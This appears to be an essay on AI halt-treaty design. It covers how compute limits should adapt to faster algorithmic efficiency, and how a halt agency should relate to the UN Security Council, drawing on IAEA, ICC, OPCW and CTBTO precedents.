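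Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's drafters use an older estimate, that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the yearly reduction at about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) estimates it at 16 to 60 times. That paper looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and it also counts improvements in post-training.

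| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where a 10²⁴ FLOP ban would have to stand after a year | Extra ability per FLOP after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9% |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 16% |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²² | 26% |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 40% |

At the fastest rate, the ban's threshold would drop almost to the level where monitoring now begins. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape registration, could perform 1.7 × 10²² operations in about twelve days at peak speed, so the agency would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters as well. These rates come from years when anyone could do the research. A halt that restricted that research would slow progress, though nobody knows by how much.

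*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reads Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation, which is too pessimistic for a halt with limits as low as MIRI's. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the threshold for the proposed ban, and 16 H100s would need about 200 years to complete it. The disclosure is still bad news, however, and a treaty with a fixed compute limit would eventually fail in the way the comment describes.

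The measure may need to change as well as the number. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, as Kaplan points out. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among freely downloadable models, those with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could game the measure.

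The agreement with the UN should therefore not mention any number or unit. It could refer to "the limits in force under the treaty". The treaty would state the purpose of the limits and the procedure for setting them, and a technical annex would hold the figures. The IAEA treats plutonium similarly. Its 8-kilogram figure is in the secretariat's technical guidance, not in the Statute or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency could revise it without any parliament's approval.

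The book treaty follows this plan, since its Executive Council can change the limits without amending the treaty. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately impose a change for thirty days. Even at the fastest rate in the table, a limit loses less than a third of its strictness in that time, so monthly decisions would be frequent enough.

The Executive Council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt a particular activity, such as training medical models, from the limits, but only a simple majority to raise the limits for everybody. This rule needs fixing, because a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence should make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, a lower limit could stand unless a majority overturned it, and a higher one could require two-thirds of the council, including both the United States and China.

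Scher and colleagues add a safeguard that makes the number matter somewhat less. Under their agreement, a monitored training run may use only techniques on an approved list. A developer who found a much more efficient method could not legally use it in such a run until the technical body added it to the list.

The Security Council could accidentally undermine the agency's limits by writing a fixed figure into a binding resolution. If the resolution bound every country to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and the agency lowered its own limit a few months later, the resolution would still have the old figure, and any permanent member could veto a correction. The resolution should instead refer to the agency's limits in force. Some governments would object, with some justification, to being bound by numbers they had no part in setting. An annual vote by all parties to confirm the limits might answer part of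 that objection.

### If the Council does nothing

The 1957 agreement does not entitle the IAEA to a reply from the Security Council. The International Criminal Court has a slightly stronger position under its own agreement with the UN. If the Council has referred a case and the Court finds that a state is refusing to co-operate, the Court tells the Council, and the Council "shall inform the Court" of "action, if any" that it has taken. The General Assembly approved that text for the UN, so there is a precedent for requiring the Council to reply, although nobody has tested whether the Assembly can bind the Council in this way.

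In practice the duty has achieved little. After the Council referred the conflict in Darfur to the Court in 2005, the judges repeatedly reported governments that had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The Council took no measures against any of those governments.

The clause would be more useful to a halt agency if the Council's failure to reply had a consequence. The agreement could give the Council 72 hours to tell the agency what it had decided, and treat silence as a decision to take no action. The deadline would matter more than the answer, because the agency's members would know when they could stop waiting.

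The treaty would then set out each party's duties, which might include stopping sales of chips, spare parts and cloud computing to the violator until inspectors certified that the run had ended. The measures would start by default, like the snapback in the Iran deal, and the board could lift them by a two-thirds vote. These duties belong in the treaty because the UN would probably not sign an agreement that planned for the UN's own failure. The relationship agreement would need only a sentence confirming that a report to the Council does not prevent the agency or its members from using their powers under the treaty in the meantime. The IAEA's Statute preserves the agency's powers in this way but does not mention those of its members.

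Supply bans do not switch off chips the violator already has. Only remote switches agreed in advance, sabotage or force are quick enough to stop a training run that will finish next week. The book treaty lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that parties might try before using force, but does not specify how long they must wait for an answer. A 72-hour deadline would fill that gap for cases that are not emergencies, though it would not legalize an otherwise unlawful strike.

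### Starting before the UN agreement exists

None of this has to be ready on the day a halt begins. The IAEA's Statute came into force 108 days before its agreement with the UN. The agency's Board of Governors and General Conference were already meeting by then, according to the protocol that the IAEA published with the agreement.

Later organizations worked for much longer without a relationship agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997, and OPCW inspectors were at work that June, but the OPCW did not sign its agreement with the UN until October 2000. Both organizations applied the agreement provisionally from signature, and it came into force in 2001, according to the OPCW. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty took effect in July 2002, but its agreement with the UN did not take effect until 4 October 2004, according to the United Nations treaty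 series (2004).

The test-ban commission is the most interesting precedent for a halt agency. States set it up in November 1996 to prepare for a treaty that has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The commission has nevertheless built a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement* describes the commission as outside the UN system, but in 2000 it became the first preparatory body to get a formal agreement with the UN. According to the CTBTO, it kept its own membership and budget.

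A preparatory commission for a halt could likewise start registering chips and training inspectors while governments were still ratifying the treaty. Like the test-ban commission, it could not demand entry to a suspected site, because on-site inspections have to wait until the treaty is in force. The halt treaty should avoid the test ban's rule on entry into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can hold up the rest. A halt needs the United States and China from the beginning, but it could do without most of the others for a few months.

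Until the UN agreement was in place, the agency would lack UN travel documents and could not ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Any willing UN member could still pass the agency's report to the Security Council, so the treaty should include the duty to report violations from the first day, as the IAEA's Statute did.
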